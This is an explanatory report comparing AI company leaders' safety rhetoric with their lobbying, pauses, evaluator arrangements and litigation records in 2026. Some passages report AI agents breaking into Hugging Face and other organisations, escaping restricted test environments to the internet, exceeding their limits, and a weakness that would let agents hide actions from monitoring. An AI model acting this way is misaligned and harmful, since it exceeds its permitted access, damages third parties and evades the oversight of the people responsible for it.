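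Attribution is simpler for Anthropic, which announced in February 2026 that the company itself was giving $20 million to Public First Action. This group favours safeguards on AI and planned to back 30 to 50 candidates from both parties. Amodei runs Anthropic, so it is fair to attribute the group's general aim to him too, although he may not agree with every candidate or advertisement. The gift shows that Anthropic will spend money on its declared position, but not why, since rules that Anthropic already follows might also help it against competitors.

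### When speech and lobbying diverge

The Future of Life Institute concluded in 2026 that "safety rhetoric outpaces revealed behavior". It said that reassuring messages from the leaders of Google DeepMind, OpenAI and xAI diverged from the companies' commercial conduct and stance on legislation. Such a difference between what a leader says publicly and what the company does or lobbies for is called a say-do gap.

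The evidence on legislation is strongest for OpenAI, which called for strict rules and then opposed a bill that was in some ways milder. The evidence is harder to interpret for Google, which opposed SB 1047 and strict EU duties on general-purpose models. Hassabis is the Google executive who warns most about extreme risk, but Pichai runs the parent company, so part of the gap between the warnings and the company's positions may be a disagreement between the two.

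The institute's own evidence on legislation hardly supports the finding for xAI. The institute lists no company position on SB 53, the RAISE Act, SB 315, the EU Act or preemption, and Musk publicly supported SB 1047. "Reassuring" is also an odd description of Musk, who told jurors in 2026 that AI "could kill us all". The case against xAI therefore has to depend on its commercial conduct.

The finding omits Meta, although Meta opposed at least as much legislation as Google did. Meta's leaders had seldom warned about extinction, so they had less to contradict. A say-do gap measures consistency, so a company can close it by warning less. Panellist Sneha Revanur leads Encode, an advocacy group that co-sponsored SB 1047, so she had campaigned for a bill that the panel was grading companies on.

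A gap can have innocent explanations, and outsiders can check what each one implies. The executive may want a different policy instrument or be worried about a different risk. Musk backed SB 1047, and xAI later sued over Colorado's 2024 AI law, as Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) reports. These acts need not conflict, because Colorado's law was mainly about a different risk, discrimination in decisions such as hiring. The explanation is more convincing if the executive has said in advance which rule he would accept.

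A company may also oppose a bill because it is badly drafted. We would then expect the company to propose specific changes and to become more supportive once lawmakers make them, as Anthropic did with SB 1047. OpenAI's letter on the same bill was much less specific, so bad drafting does not explain OpenAI's opposition well.

A company can reasonably prefer federal law to state law, since 50 different sets of rules would be expensive to follow and an AI disaster would not be confined to one state. This explanation for opposing a state law is credible if the company pursues a federal law at least as strong. OpenAI did not do so in March 2025, when it asked the federal government for relief from state laws and offered a voluntary partnership in exchange. By June 2026 it was asking for binding federal duties, which made its explanation much more credible.

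In September, Lehane admitted that OpenAI had not endorsed some of the California bills before, and said that it had reconsidered "in light of the recent jump in capabilities". NDTV reports that the company had lobbied against some of them. OpenAI did have new evidence, because its agents had broken into the AI platform Hugging Face in July. But the break-in also angered the public and made regulation more likely, so even a company that wasn't worried about the risks would have had a reason to call for rules it could help write. The timing is consistent with both explanations. How OpenAI behaves after the alarm fades will be better evidence, especially if a bill then contains something it dislikes.

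### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026 President Trump and executives from six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a one-page voluntary agreement. The executives were Pichai, Amodei, Zuckerberg, Musk, Jensen Huang of Nvidia and, for OpenAI, Brockman. The accord covers internal controls, audits and board oversight, according to *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026).

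The companies agreed to monitor what their models can do and whether they behave as intended, including whether they break into other systems. An internal team would check that the monitoring works, and an independent outside auditor or evaluator would check it again. An independent board committee would receive both sets of findings and make sure the company fixed any problems. The signatories committed to this whether or not governments later require it, according to Yeni Şafak's *Trump signs 'Super Intelligence' safety accord with tech CEOs*.

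They did not accept a legal duty. Trump called the accord "morally binding", but nobody can enforce it in court. Business Standard's *US AI accord* points out that the agreement also creates no common, government-appointed auditor and sets no single testing method. Press accounts of the text mention no licence, no power to block a release and no duty to publish what the auditors find. A company could therefore choose a lenient auditor, keep the report private and still claim to have complied.

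Agreeing to outside audits was a larger step for Google and Meta than for OpenAI and Anthropic. OpenAI and Anthropic had already endorsed an Illinois law that requires yearly audits, so the accord committed them to less than they had accepted. Google and Meta's trade association had opposed that law. Their acceptance of a voluntary audit suggests that they may have disliked compulsion, or compulsion by a state. Brockman's signature is consistent with his political committee's aims, because an opponent of mandatory testing could support a voluntary audit.

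Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord* reported that Satya Nadella, Jeff Bezos and several other executives attended the White House meeting without signing the accord. This is poor evidence that they opposed it, since it is unclear whether anyone asked them to sign. Zuckerberg called the accord a starting point for standards across the industry, and according to its text, governments might eventually write the measures into law.

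### The bill before the new Congress

The bill most likely to become such a law is the FRONTIER Act, from the Republican Jay Obernolte and the Democrat Lori Trahan. It covers developers that train models with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. The draft released in June would have preempted state laws for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). The version introduced in July would bar states from imposing new requirements on AI developers for risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting.

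Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026) report in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* that Democrats won both chambers of Congress in November. On 19 November Trahan published a summary of a revised bill with "floor preemption", under which federal law would set a minimum and stricter state laws would survive, but she had not released the full text by the end of the month. Crowell & Moring, in *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026), considers the scope and timing of any law uncertain with a Republican still in the White House.

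The revision separates two things that companies usually request together, a strong national rule and freedom from state rules. Matt Schruers, who runs CCIA, told a panel on 1 December that "preemption for its own sake is not really an objective" and that the industry wanted one harmonised national approach (Keith, 2026, *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*). A federal floor wouldn't give him that, because a company would still have to follow California's law wherever it was stricter.

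OpenAI faces a harder choice than CCIA because it has said it wants a higher safety standard as well as a single one. In July, when the Obernolte–Trahan draft would have overridden state laws, Lehane called the work on it "a productive step forward". If OpenAI opposes the revised bill mainly because stricter state laws would survive, that would suggest it cares more about having one set of rules than about how strict they are.

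## Calls to slow down and what the companies did

An AI company can slow down without waiting for Congress. It can delay training its next model, keep a finished one off the market or let outsiders monitor its work. In 2026 the leaders of several companies said they were willing to do some of this, usually if their rivals did the same. A promise to slow down or accept a rule only under stated conditions is a conditional offer, and headlines often leave out the conditions.

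### The terms of an offer

To understand such an offer, a reader needs to know what would stop, what would trigger the stop, who else would have to join, how anyone would check that they had, who would judge whether the conditions were met, and what would end the slowdown. An executive who leaves any of these unspecified can decide it later in the company's favour.

Demis Hassabis made one of the simplest offers. At Davos in January 2026, an interviewer asked whether he would advocate a pause if every other company and country paused too, and he said he thought he would. The interviewer had supplied the only condition, and it was so demanding that Hassabis was unlikely ever to have to act on his answer. An offer like that is cheap, because

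expected cost of an offer = P(conditions are met) × cost of keeping it

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a pause would cost a company $10 billion and that there is a 2% chance of everyone else joining. Offering to pause if everyone else does then costs $200 million on average, and a chief executive who thinks the danger is trivial might pay that for the goodwill. Readers can therefore check whether the speaker also tries to make a joint pause possible. Hassabis published a paper on international standards six months later, which is modest evidence that he wanted others to join.

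Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) quotes Altman telling a podcast in July, after the Hugging Face break-in, "We may have to pace the rate of AI development", so that society had time to harden itself against new capabilities. He attached no condition about rivals, but by saying "may" he also avoided committing OpenAI to slowing down. His reason implies a different end point from the one Amodei proposed in September, when Amodei wanted time to make the models themselves safer.

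On 28 July, more than 1,200 employees of the leading AI companies published a letter called "Pacing the Frontier". They urged Washington to back international work on the "technical and governance tools" needed to pace automated AI development, according to MLex's *Frontier US AI employees call for 'pacing' of development* (2026). *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (Nolan, 2026) describes these as tools for slowing down if it ever becomes necessary. OpenAI and Anthropic both endorsed the letter, according to *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace* by Mowshowitz, who blogs as thezvi. Because the signers did not ask anyone to slow down yet, the endorsements did not commit either company to doing so.

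Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, went further on 6 September and called for the whole industry to slow down. Constantin (2026), in *An OpenAI slowdown, argued by the man running research*, points out that on the same day OpenAI reported 3.1 workdays by its AI agents for every human workday. Pachocki may have been sincere, but OpenAI was speeding up its research at the time.

In his September essay, Amodei promised that Anthropic would admit embedded evaluators whatever its rivals did. It would limit its rate of progress only if the other leading companies in democratic countries did too, with help from governments because some forms of coordination are "legally challenging". A global slowdown would also need authoritarian governments to join. He said that pacing "does not mean halting model training or technical progress". He thought an extra year or two would greatly reduce the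 risk, because researchers could study today's models in ways that the weaker models of 2023 hadn't allowed.

Amodei did not want China to overtake the United States during a slowdown, and he backed restrictions on chip exports to prevent it, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development*. The commentator Alberto writes in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that Trump rejected the slowdown and that Beijing dismissed it as a "Cold War playbook". Because both governments were opposed, Amodei's conditional promises were unlikely to require much of Anthropic soon, so his promise on evaluators is the most useful one for readers to check.

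Altman responded to Amodei by matching his promise on evaluators. Musk said "Dario is right" and added that research was unlikely to slow, but that companies could withhold new capabilities from the public, according to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*. Withholding them would do little about Amodei's main worry, which is companies using AI internally to build more powerful AI. Mark Zuckerberg gave the proposal the least support. He implied that the industry didn't need a general slowdown, but pointed out that Meta had delayed its Muse model over safety and security concerns, as ETV Bharat reported in *Zuckerberg Says Meta Delayed Muse AI Launch Over Safety Concerns*.

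Altman kept working on the idea after news coverage died down. The Information's *OpenAI's 'Pacing 2.0' Problem* reports that in October he took OpenAI's staff through three proposals that the industry had discussed. On 30 November, a few hours after Amodei proposed a law, Altman and Greg Brockman published an essay on limits to superintelligence. The Free Press Journal's *ChatGPT Turns 4* and Diario TI's *OpenAI propone limitar cuánto puede superar la IA a las personas* describe OpenAI's proposal, and Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera* describes Amodei's. The table compares them with his September plan.

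| Term | Amodei, September | Altman and Brockman, November | Amodei's proposed law, November |
|---|---|---|---|
| What would slow | The rate at which models improve | Progress past agreed capability thresholds | Progress past thresholds, and the use of much more capable models to build successors |
| Trigger | Already present, in his view | A model reaches a threshold without sufficient safeguards | A model passes a threshold without matching safety gains, or is much more capable than the last |
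| Who must join | Leading companies in democratic countries, then other governments | The leading AI companies | Every leading company, by law |
| How to check | Embedded evaluators | A measure called perplexity, with other tests | Official or licensed testers, and embedded evaluators |
| Who judges | Left to companies and governments | Not stated | A qualified agency |
| What ends it | Safety work keeps up | Proof of sufficient safeguards | Matching safety gains, or the end of a 60 to 90-day wait |

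Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts the next word of a text. A model that gives every correct word a probability of one in ten has a perplexity of 10, and a better model scores lower. Pachocki admitted that perplexity is hard to compare between companies and misses gains from techniques such as step-by-step reasoning. A company's models could therefore become much more capable without the agreed measure showing it. OpenAI also calculates its figures with internal code, so outsiders can't verify them.

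The two companies disagree mainly about who should decide. OpenAI would rely on an agreement between companies, while Amodei wants regulators to be able to block training or release. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* (2026) describes his proposal as more detailed than those of other large technology companies, but quotes Representative Greg Casar, who wants a ban on AI "too powerful for humans to control".

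Each company has also made a promise that doesn't depend on what its rivals do. Amodei says that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that AI couldn't be built safely. Altman and Brockman say that OpenAI would rather never build superintelligence than build it in a way that gives up human control. In both cases, the company itself would decide whether the condition had been met.

### A game between two companies

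Two executives can both say "We would slow down if others did" and intend to behave quite differently. Suppose two companies each choose whether to slow down or race. A company's payoff is 4 if both slow down, 2 if both race, 0 if it slows down alone, and T if it races alone. The probability that its rival slows down is p.

Payoff from slowing = 4p

Payoff from racing = Tp + 2(1 − p)

If racing alone pays 3, slowing is at least as good as racing when 4p ≥ p + 2, so p must be at least two-thirds. If racing alone pays 5, the condition becomes 4p ≥ 3p + 2, which would require p to be at least 2. A probability can't exceed 1, so this company never slows down without enforcement.

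An executive's fear of the technology affects T, the value they place on racing while their rival slows down. T is low for an executive who thinks a reckless winner would probably be caught in the disaster, and high for one who expects to win the market and come to no harm. Both prefer everyone slowing down (4) to everyone racing (2), so both can honestly tell an interviewer that they want everyone to slow down. But if the rival does slow down, only the first executive has a reason to do the same.

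Axios calls the companies' situation a prisoner's dilemma, which fits if the payoff for racing alone is 5. If the payoff is 3, economists call it an assurance game, and good information about rivals may be enough to fix it, because a company that sees its rival slowing will want to slow too. A prisoner's dilemma needs a different remedy, because a company that sees its rival slowing knows it can safely cheat.

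If the second company is fined 1.5 for racing, slowing becomes worthwhile for it once p reaches one-half. If inspectors catch only half of the cheating, the fine has to be 3 to have the same effect. Readers can use this to tell the two executives apart, at least roughly. Both will want the rival inspected, but the one who would cheat has more reason to resist inspections and fines at his own company.

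Repetition can partly replace a fine. If each company expects its rival to respond to a single betrayal by racing in every later round, both may keep slowing down even when the payoff for racing alone is 5, as long as each values the next round at least a third as much as the present one. But companies that fear AI will soon improve itself can't count on a next round, because a company that got far enough ahead might never have to face its rivals again.

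A slowdown is also harder to coordinate when more companies have to take part. If a company has five rivals instead of one, any of them can spoil the slowdown by racing. For there to be a two-thirds chance that all five slow down, each must be about 92% likely to do so, assuming they decide independently (0.92⁵ ≈ 0.66). An executive who insists that a slowdown include every company in every country may be describing the problem accurately, but nobody is likely to accept an offer on those terms.

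### Cheap talk and costly signals

In 1982 the economists Vincent Crawford and Joel Sobel worked out how much a listener can learn from cheap talk, a statement that the speaker can make without expense or penalty and the listener cannot check. In their standard example, the speaker knows a number between 0 and 1, with every value equally likely, and the listener doesn't. The listener wants to act on the true number, while the speaker wants the listener to act as if it were somewhat higher. Each one's loss is proportional to the square of the distance between the listener's action and the action they want.

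Suppose the number is the danger of AI, the listener is a regulator, and an executive wants the regulator to act as if the danger were 0.1 higher than it is. The executive can then credibly say only whether the danger is above or below 0.3. The regulator would ignore a more precise figure because the executive would inflate it. If the executive wants that gap to be 0.25 or more, the regulator learns nothing. Real regulators don't know an executive's exact bias, but the example shows why a precise figure from someone with a stake in the decision may be no more informative than a vague warning.

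Costs can make a claim believable, as Michael Spence showed in 1973 with a model of education. Suppose employers would pay an able worker 2 and a less able one 1, but can't tell them apart. A year of study costs the able worker 0.5 and the less able worker 1. If employers pay 2 to anyone with a year and a half of study, the able worker can spend 0.75 to earn an extra 1. The less able worker would have to spend 1.5. Only the able worker studies, so employers can tell who is able from the degree, even if the course teaches nothing useful.

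A signal can distinguish two types of worker if it is harder for one type to send than for the other, but not if it is equally hard for both. Even a billion-dollar pause is therefore poor evidence of an executive's fear if an unworried executive would also have had to pause.

Andrew Imbrie, Owen Daniels and Helen Toner applied this theory to AI in *Decoding Intentions* (2023), a report from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology. They describe four mechanisms, which political scientists had developed to study signals between governments:

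- Tying hands means making a public promise that would be costly to break.
- Sunk costs are costs that the sender pays at the start and cannot recover.
- Instalment costs continue for as long as the sender keeps the commitment.
- Reducible costs also come at the start, but the sender can recover them over time by acting in certain ways. An investment in models whose workings people can understand is an example, because it pays off if the company goes on to use them.

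"Decoding Intentions", a 2023 paper co-written by Helen Toner, cites Anthropic's decision to hold back its Claude model in 2022 until OpenAI had released ChatGPT. It treats the delay as a credible sign of restraint because Anthropic gave up the chance to be first. Toner sat on OpenAI's board when the paper was written, so she was praising a competitor at her own organisation's expense, which makes the judgment easier to trust.

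Amodei says that Anthropic has often given up revenue or part of its lead for its mission. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz (2026) accepts that the company sometimes does the right thing even when that hurts it in the near term, but says that at other times it doesn't, and that sometimes circumstances leave it no choice. The theory helps to separate these cases, but it has to be applied to each act individually.

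### Anthropic's pause pledge

In its 2023 Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets out how it will handle dangerous capabilities, Anthropic promised to pause training of more powerful models if its safety measures fell behind. It dropped the pledge in February 2026. Under the new version, it would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor, Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*.

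Anyone could verify the change by comparing the two versions of the policy. Breaking the old pledge would have embarrassed Anthropic, which recruits on its reputation for caution. But Anthropic could rewrite its own policy, and changing a promise in advance is less embarrassing than breaking it when a dangerous model is ready to train. Critics noticed, and Transformer, a publication on AI policy, ran the headline *The end of voluntary pauses*.

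The change is weak evidence of what Anthropic's leaders believe. In the two-company game, a company gains nothing by slowing down alone, so an executive who is worried but has lost hope that rivals will follow has a reason to drop the pledge, and one who was never worried would be glad to drop it too. Anthropic may also have had a legal motive, since a company that expects to sell shares to the public has reason to avoid firm promises it might have to break. It submitted its draft prospectus in June, four months after the change, but that timing doesn't show that lawyers asked for the change.

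If rivals copy the new condition, two companies that are level would not have to pause, because neither would have a significant lead. The rule would therefore require a pause mainly when a company could pause without losing its lead, and not in a close race, when companies are most tempted to cut corners.

Nine months after the removal, Anthropic postponed training its next model although no pledge required it to, so the removal was not a reliable guide to the company's conduct.

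### Pauses and a shelved model

OpenAI's first pauses followed the Hugging Face break-in. Heath (2026), in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training*, reported on 18 August that the company had paused frontier training and moved resources to safety. The pauses were narrower than that description suggests. For two weeks, OpenAI stopped reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and is rewarded for success, on models it was preparing for release. It also kept its largest planned reinforcement learning run on hold until 28 August, according to its account in *Path to Astra*.

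In September, OpenAI paused again after a research model exploited a configuration error to gain limited access to the internet. This time it stopped training its most capable models and restricted their use inside the company. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* quotes OpenAI's statement that it resumed training on 1 October.

OpenAI later wrote that the September pause put it at a real competitive disadvantage. That is plausible, but outsiders can't easily measure the effect of eleven days of lost training. They also had to take the company's word for much of what happened. OpenAI itself decided when its safeguards were good enough, and it announced the restart on 23 October, more than three weeks after it happened, in *Securing our frontier model training environment*.

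Independent groups could check only part of the work. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, and Redwood Research, a safety research group, had reviewed OpenAI's internal systems earlier in the year. They reported several new weaknesses, including one that agents could have used to hide hundreds of actions from monitoring. OpenAI told them it had patched every weakness affecting its production safeguards, but the groups had not verified the fixes, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026).

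Security concerns explain OpenAI's September pause about as well as fear of extinction does. When OpenAI set teams of agents to attack its defences, the agents escaped their restricted environments and reached the live internet. OpenAI has told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents, and each of them might sue. To use invented numbers, if a company with a worried leader had a 95% chance of pausing after such an incident, and a company with an unworried leader had an 85% chance, a reader who was 50% confident that the leader was worried would be only 53% confident after seeing the pause. The pause does show that OpenAI will stop training when it loses control of its own systems, which is useful to know whatever Altman privately believes.

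OpenAI's decision to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra, a successor to its flagship model, is similar evidence. Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported in September that OpenAI had planned to release the model to the public in October, but that it didn't reliably stay within its limits in internal tests. OpenAI gave up the sales an upgrade would have brought, although customers could still use GPT-6 Astra. Nobody outside the company could repeat the tests. A company interested only in profit could have made the same decision, because a model that exceeds its limits might do to a customer's systems what OpenAI's agents had done to Hugging Face.

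Although one model was withheld, OpenAI and Anthropic both kept releasing frontier models that autumn and said they meant to slow the pace, not stop, according to *Страх от загуба на контрол*, a Bulgarian news report.

Anthropic's summer pauses resemble OpenAI's. In July Anthropic disclosed that Claude models had broken into three real organisations during misconfigured tests. By the end of August it had halted cybersecurity evaluations run by outsiders, and it paused its riskier reinforcement learning for several weeks, according to its post *Improving our alignment and security efforts*. Angry victims and possible lawsuits would also have given a company good reason to take these steps.

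The delay that Amodei announced on 30 November is better evidence, because he said that no incident had prompted it. Anthropic moved the pretraining of its next model, the first stage, in which a model learns from a large amount of text, from November to January. The delay would last at least six weeks and could be extended. Diario TI also reports that dozens of technical staff had moved to safety and security work, with more than 100 to follow, and that Anthropic had found and fixed more than 18,000 internal security problems. Anthropic would have had some reason to move the staff even if the danger of extinction were small, because better security is useful anyway.

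A six-week delay matters in a field this fast, but the timing reduced the commercial loss. Anthropic had released two new models, Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2, earlier in November, so it still had new products to sell. Its shares rose 5% on the day of the announcement. They had been volatile since its listing and may have risen for other reasons, but the rise doesn't suggest that investors thought the delay would be expensive.

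A company that wasn't worried might also have delayed pretraining to impress the lawmakers who would take control of Congress in January. Outsiders can't easily tell whether pretraining would otherwise have begun in November. Anthropic's internal schedules would show this, if the company let an evaluator see and report them. In early December the delay was still in force, so it was too soon to say whether Anthropic would extend it or start on time.

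In the same essay, Amodei also promised that for the first 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier, Anthropic won't use it for research to make future models more capable. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026) reports that the wait could grow over time. Amodei presents Anthropic's voluntary measures as experiments, not permanent commitments, so ending them would embarrass the company less than breaking a pledge would.

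Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, calls the 14-day wait hopelessly inadequate. He assumes six more generations of Claude between the start of rapid self-improvement and a critical level of capability, which he considers optimistic. Six waits would then add 84 days. The actual delay may be shorter, because researchers could keep using the previous model while they waited.

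Amodei's proposed law would make everyone wait 60 to 90 days, four to six times as long as the wait Anthropic accepts alone. We would expect this from the executive in the assurance game, who will slow down much more if rivals must too, but also from someone who asks for a strict law because he doubts Congress will pass it. If a bill with a 60-day wait comes close to passing, Anthropic's lobbying on that clause will help show which description fits Amodei.

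### Evaluators inside the companies

Embedded evaluators have an advantage over a pause as a signal, because a company with something to hide should have more to lose from hosting them than a company without. Each month, the evaluators may learn a trade secret or find a problem that the company doesn't want published, and the company can avoid further risk by withdrawing their access. The signal's value depends on who the evaluators are, what they can see and what they can publish.

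The consulting firm Accenture was an easy first choice of partner for Anthropic. The two companies had been running a joint business group since December 2025, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*. On 18 September, Anthropic announced the partnership in *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) and said that each company expected to invest at least $1 billion in evaluation capacity over five years.

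On the same day, more than 100 researchers and practitioners signed AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026). They said evaluators should have full editorial control, no payment that depends on their findings, and no other significant commercial business with the companies they assess. Accenture appears to fail the last condition. It might still do honest work, but it has more to lose from an unwelcome finding than an evaluator with no other contracts with Anthropic.

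The right to publish was harder to settle. Amodei had said that evaluators should be able to publish their key findings "without editorial control", and OpenAI had promised them editorial independence. But *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews*, a Reuters report in The Indian Express, cites two anonymous sources who said both companies were privately seeking strict control over publication as late as 5 October. One source said Anthropic's position in talks with some evaluators had changed by 8 October.

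Anthropic told Reuters that this did not accurately describe all its discussions, and that it left control of methods, conclusions and publications to evaluators it already knew. It acknowledged reserving the right to approve reports by new evaluators. OpenAI said it wanted to redact confidential information but not to approve whole reports. A wish to protect trade secrets is enough to explain these positions without assuming bad faith. But outsiders may need information that a company treats as a trade secret in order to judge a risk, and the company decides what to treat that way.

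By mid-October Anthropic had partly kept its promise. It announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that a team from METR had begun receiving employee-like access and would publish its risk assessments. METR is a better test of the promise than Accenture because it is a nonprofit whose reputation depends on finding problems, and it had already published an unflattering investigation of OpenAI. If Anthropic cut METR's access, METR could say so publicly, which would make it harder for Anthropic to withdraw quietly.

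OpenAI's promise had a weaker outcome. On 16 November it signed agreements with four outside assessors, including METR and Apollo Research, for a first phase of work. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the choice of assessors but says that the arrangement falls short of the employee-level access Altman had promised. He also notes that OpenAI did not mention Altman's pledge and described the arrangement as fulfilling the White House accord, which asked for less. The first phase may still lead to fuller access, but at the end of November it was fair to say that OpenAI had only partly kept the promise.

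A dispute over staff makes OpenAI's commitment harder to assess. In October it dismissed three employees for breaking its rules on sensitive information. Two of them, Mikita Balesni and Tomek Korbak, believe the reason was how they communicated with outside evaluators, according to a CNBC report reprinted in Formosa Deportiva's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026). OpenAI disputes this, and outsiders can't tell who is right without seeing the messages. But embedded evaluators depend on conversations with staff, and they will learn less if staff are afraid to talk to them.

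Evaluators can also serve commercial purposes. They may reassure customers and shareholders, and a company that has let them in voluntarily can tell lawmakers that it doesn't need an official inspector. These motives would be enough to explain why a company would choose a friendly evaluator and limit its access, but they explain much less well why it would give a critical evaluator free access and the right to publish.

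Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) proposes that evaluators check a developer's specific safety claims and publicly report whether they are accurate. Several claims in Amodei's November essay are specific enough to check this way. METR could check the training schedule to see whether Anthropic postponed a run it had planned for November, and the logs to see whether researchers left each new model alone for 14 days.

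## Court records and leaked documents

In a US civil lawsuit, each side can demand the other's emails, messages and private notes, and can question witnesses under oath. This can give outsiders dated records of what executives wrote to colleagues, often years before anyone thought of suing. Lawyers can also compel evidence from people who would rather stay silent, including former staff whose exit agreements had kept them quiet. MLex (2025) reported that a judge upheld an order requiring Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's former chief scientist, to give Elon Musk's lawyers a memo he had written about Greg Brockman. OpenAI's board had read the memo before it fired Sam Altman in 2023.

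The lawsuit Musk v. Altman is probably the best source so far on how an AI company's founders talked in private about danger, rivals and money.

### The claims and the verdict

Musk helped found OpenAI as a nonprofit in 2015 and gave it about $38 million. He left its board in 2018, started xAI in 2023 and sued in 2024. He accused Altman and Brockman of breaching a charitable trust and unjustly enriching themselves by turning a charity into a business, and Microsoft of helping them. He wanted the court to order the defendants to pay up to $150 billion to OpenAI's nonprofit, remove the two men from their posts and unwind the for-profit company, according to *OpenAI's Sam Altman takes the stand to fend off Elon Musk's accusations* (Ruwitch, 2026). OpenAI replied that it had never promised to remain a nonprofit forever, that Musk had supported a for-profit arm, and that he was trying to damage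 a competitor.

On 18 May 2026, after a three-week trial in Oakland, nine jurors took less than two hours to find unanimously that Elon Musk had sued OpenAI too late. The verdict was advisory, but Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers agreed with it and dismissed the case, according to WMOT's *Jury dismisses all claims in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI* (2026). The time limit for suing was three years for breach of charitable trust and two for unjust enrichment, according to Free Press Journal's *'The Judge & Jury Never Actually Ruled On The Merits'*.

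The jurors therefore had to decide when Musk's time limit for suing began. They did not decide whether OpenAI had made its donors a binding promise, whether anyone broke it, or whether Altman and Brockman lied. Both sides made claims that went beyond the jury's finding. OpenAI's lawyer, William Savitt, said it confirmed that the suit was a "hypocritical attempt to sabotage a competitor". Musk said there was no question that Altman and Brockman had stolen a charity, and promised to appeal. The headline of International Business Times' *Musk-Altman Feud Latest* (2026) refers to a different appeal, in xAI's separate lawsuit over trade secrets.

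The judge also tried to keep the dangers of AI out of the courtroom. "This is not a trial on the safety risks of artificial intelligence," she told the lawyers, according to ABC News' *Worries about AI's risks to humanity loom over the trial* (2026). Information about the founders' fears came out incidentally, and neither side had to prove whether those fears were sincere.

### How lawyers choose exhibits

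Lawyers read thousands of messages to find the few that help their client. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an honest executive writes something that looks damning on its own once in every 2,000 messages, and a dishonest one does so once in every 500. In 20,000 messages, the honest executive writes ten such lines and the dishonest one writes 40. A lawyer who has time to show the jury only ten can find enough from either executive. The number of bad exhibits is therefore very weak evidence of dishonesty. Readers can learn more from how hard the worst exhibit is to explain innocently when read with the surrounding messages.

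Selective disclosure means releasing true information while withholding other information that would change how people interpret it. Musk's lawyers did this with notes of a September 2017 phone call. They wrote in their filing that Musk had insisted that OpenAI remain "essentially [a] philanthropic endeavor". OpenAI's *The truth Elon left out* (2026) prints more of the notes. The fuller quotation helps OpenAI because it shows Musk asking how to "transition from non-profit to something" that was essentially philanthropic "and is B-corp or C-corp or something". A C-corp is an ordinary company, and the founders used "B-corp" for a company that makes profits but also has a public mission.

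But OpenAI, as a party to the case, also chose what to include in its post. It coloured some lines for emphasis and replaced part of the most disputed journal entry with an ellipsis.

Most of the important emails are in *OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)*, an online compilation whose editor checked every message against the originals. The texts are reliable, but the compilation contains only what the court released and what OpenAI chose to publish, with some passages blacked out. The founders also deliberately left things out of their emails. In December 2018, Altman offered to discuss fundraising and hardware with Musk but wrote that he "would prefer not to put either of those in email". Private messages can also be carefully drafted. In October 2022, when Musk complained by text about OpenAI's $20 billion valuation, Altman asked Shivon Zilis, an OpenAI board member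 close to Musk, to look over his reply before he sent it.

### The founding emails

In his first pitch to Musk, in May 2015, Altman wrote that it was almost certainly impossible to stop humanity from developing AI, so it would be good "for someone other than Google to do it first". He promised to "aggressively support all regulation". The next month he added that safety should be "a first-class requirement", and suggested delaying a public letter on regulation until the new project was under way.

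Musk had called AI humanity's biggest existential threat the year before, so anyone who wanted his money had a reason to sound worried about AI and Google. Altman's later proposal is somewhat better evidence of concern because it would have limited his own freedom. In November 2015, he suggested bylaws requiring the board to approve the release of any technology that could endanger humanity, and he suggested that researchers' contracts refer to this rule.

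Musk was the one paying, so he had less need to impress the others. In February 2016, while telling Brockman to offer recruits higher pay, he wrote that Google's DeepMind was causing him "extreme mental stress" and that its victory would be "really bad news". This is good evidence that he feared a rival's control of AI, but weaker evidence that he feared extinction, because he was complaining about DeepMind's "one mind to rule the world philosophy".

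Brockman and Sutskever sent the most revealing message to Musk and Altman on 20 September 2017, when the four were negotiating over a for-profit company. They told Musk that his proposed structure would let him become "a dictator" if he chose to. They asked Altman, "Is AGI truly your primary motivation?" They also admitted that the prospect of financial return had driven their own decisions. Nine minutes later Musk replied that he had had enough and would not keep funding OpenAI unless they firmly committed to staying.

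That admission about money is a statement against interest, which is often thought more credible because it harms the speaker. If the two had been pretending to worry about concentrated power to please Musk, their donor, they would hardly have accused him of seeking it. But they did have something to gain, since less control for Musk would have meant more for them.

Some of the private messages can be set beside public statements from within a few months.

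| Subject | Private text | Public statement | Comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Racing | Brockman to Musk, January 2018: "It doesn't matter who wins if everyone dies" | OpenAI Charter, April 2018: OpenAI will stop competing with a safety-conscious project that is close to AGI, and help it | They agree |
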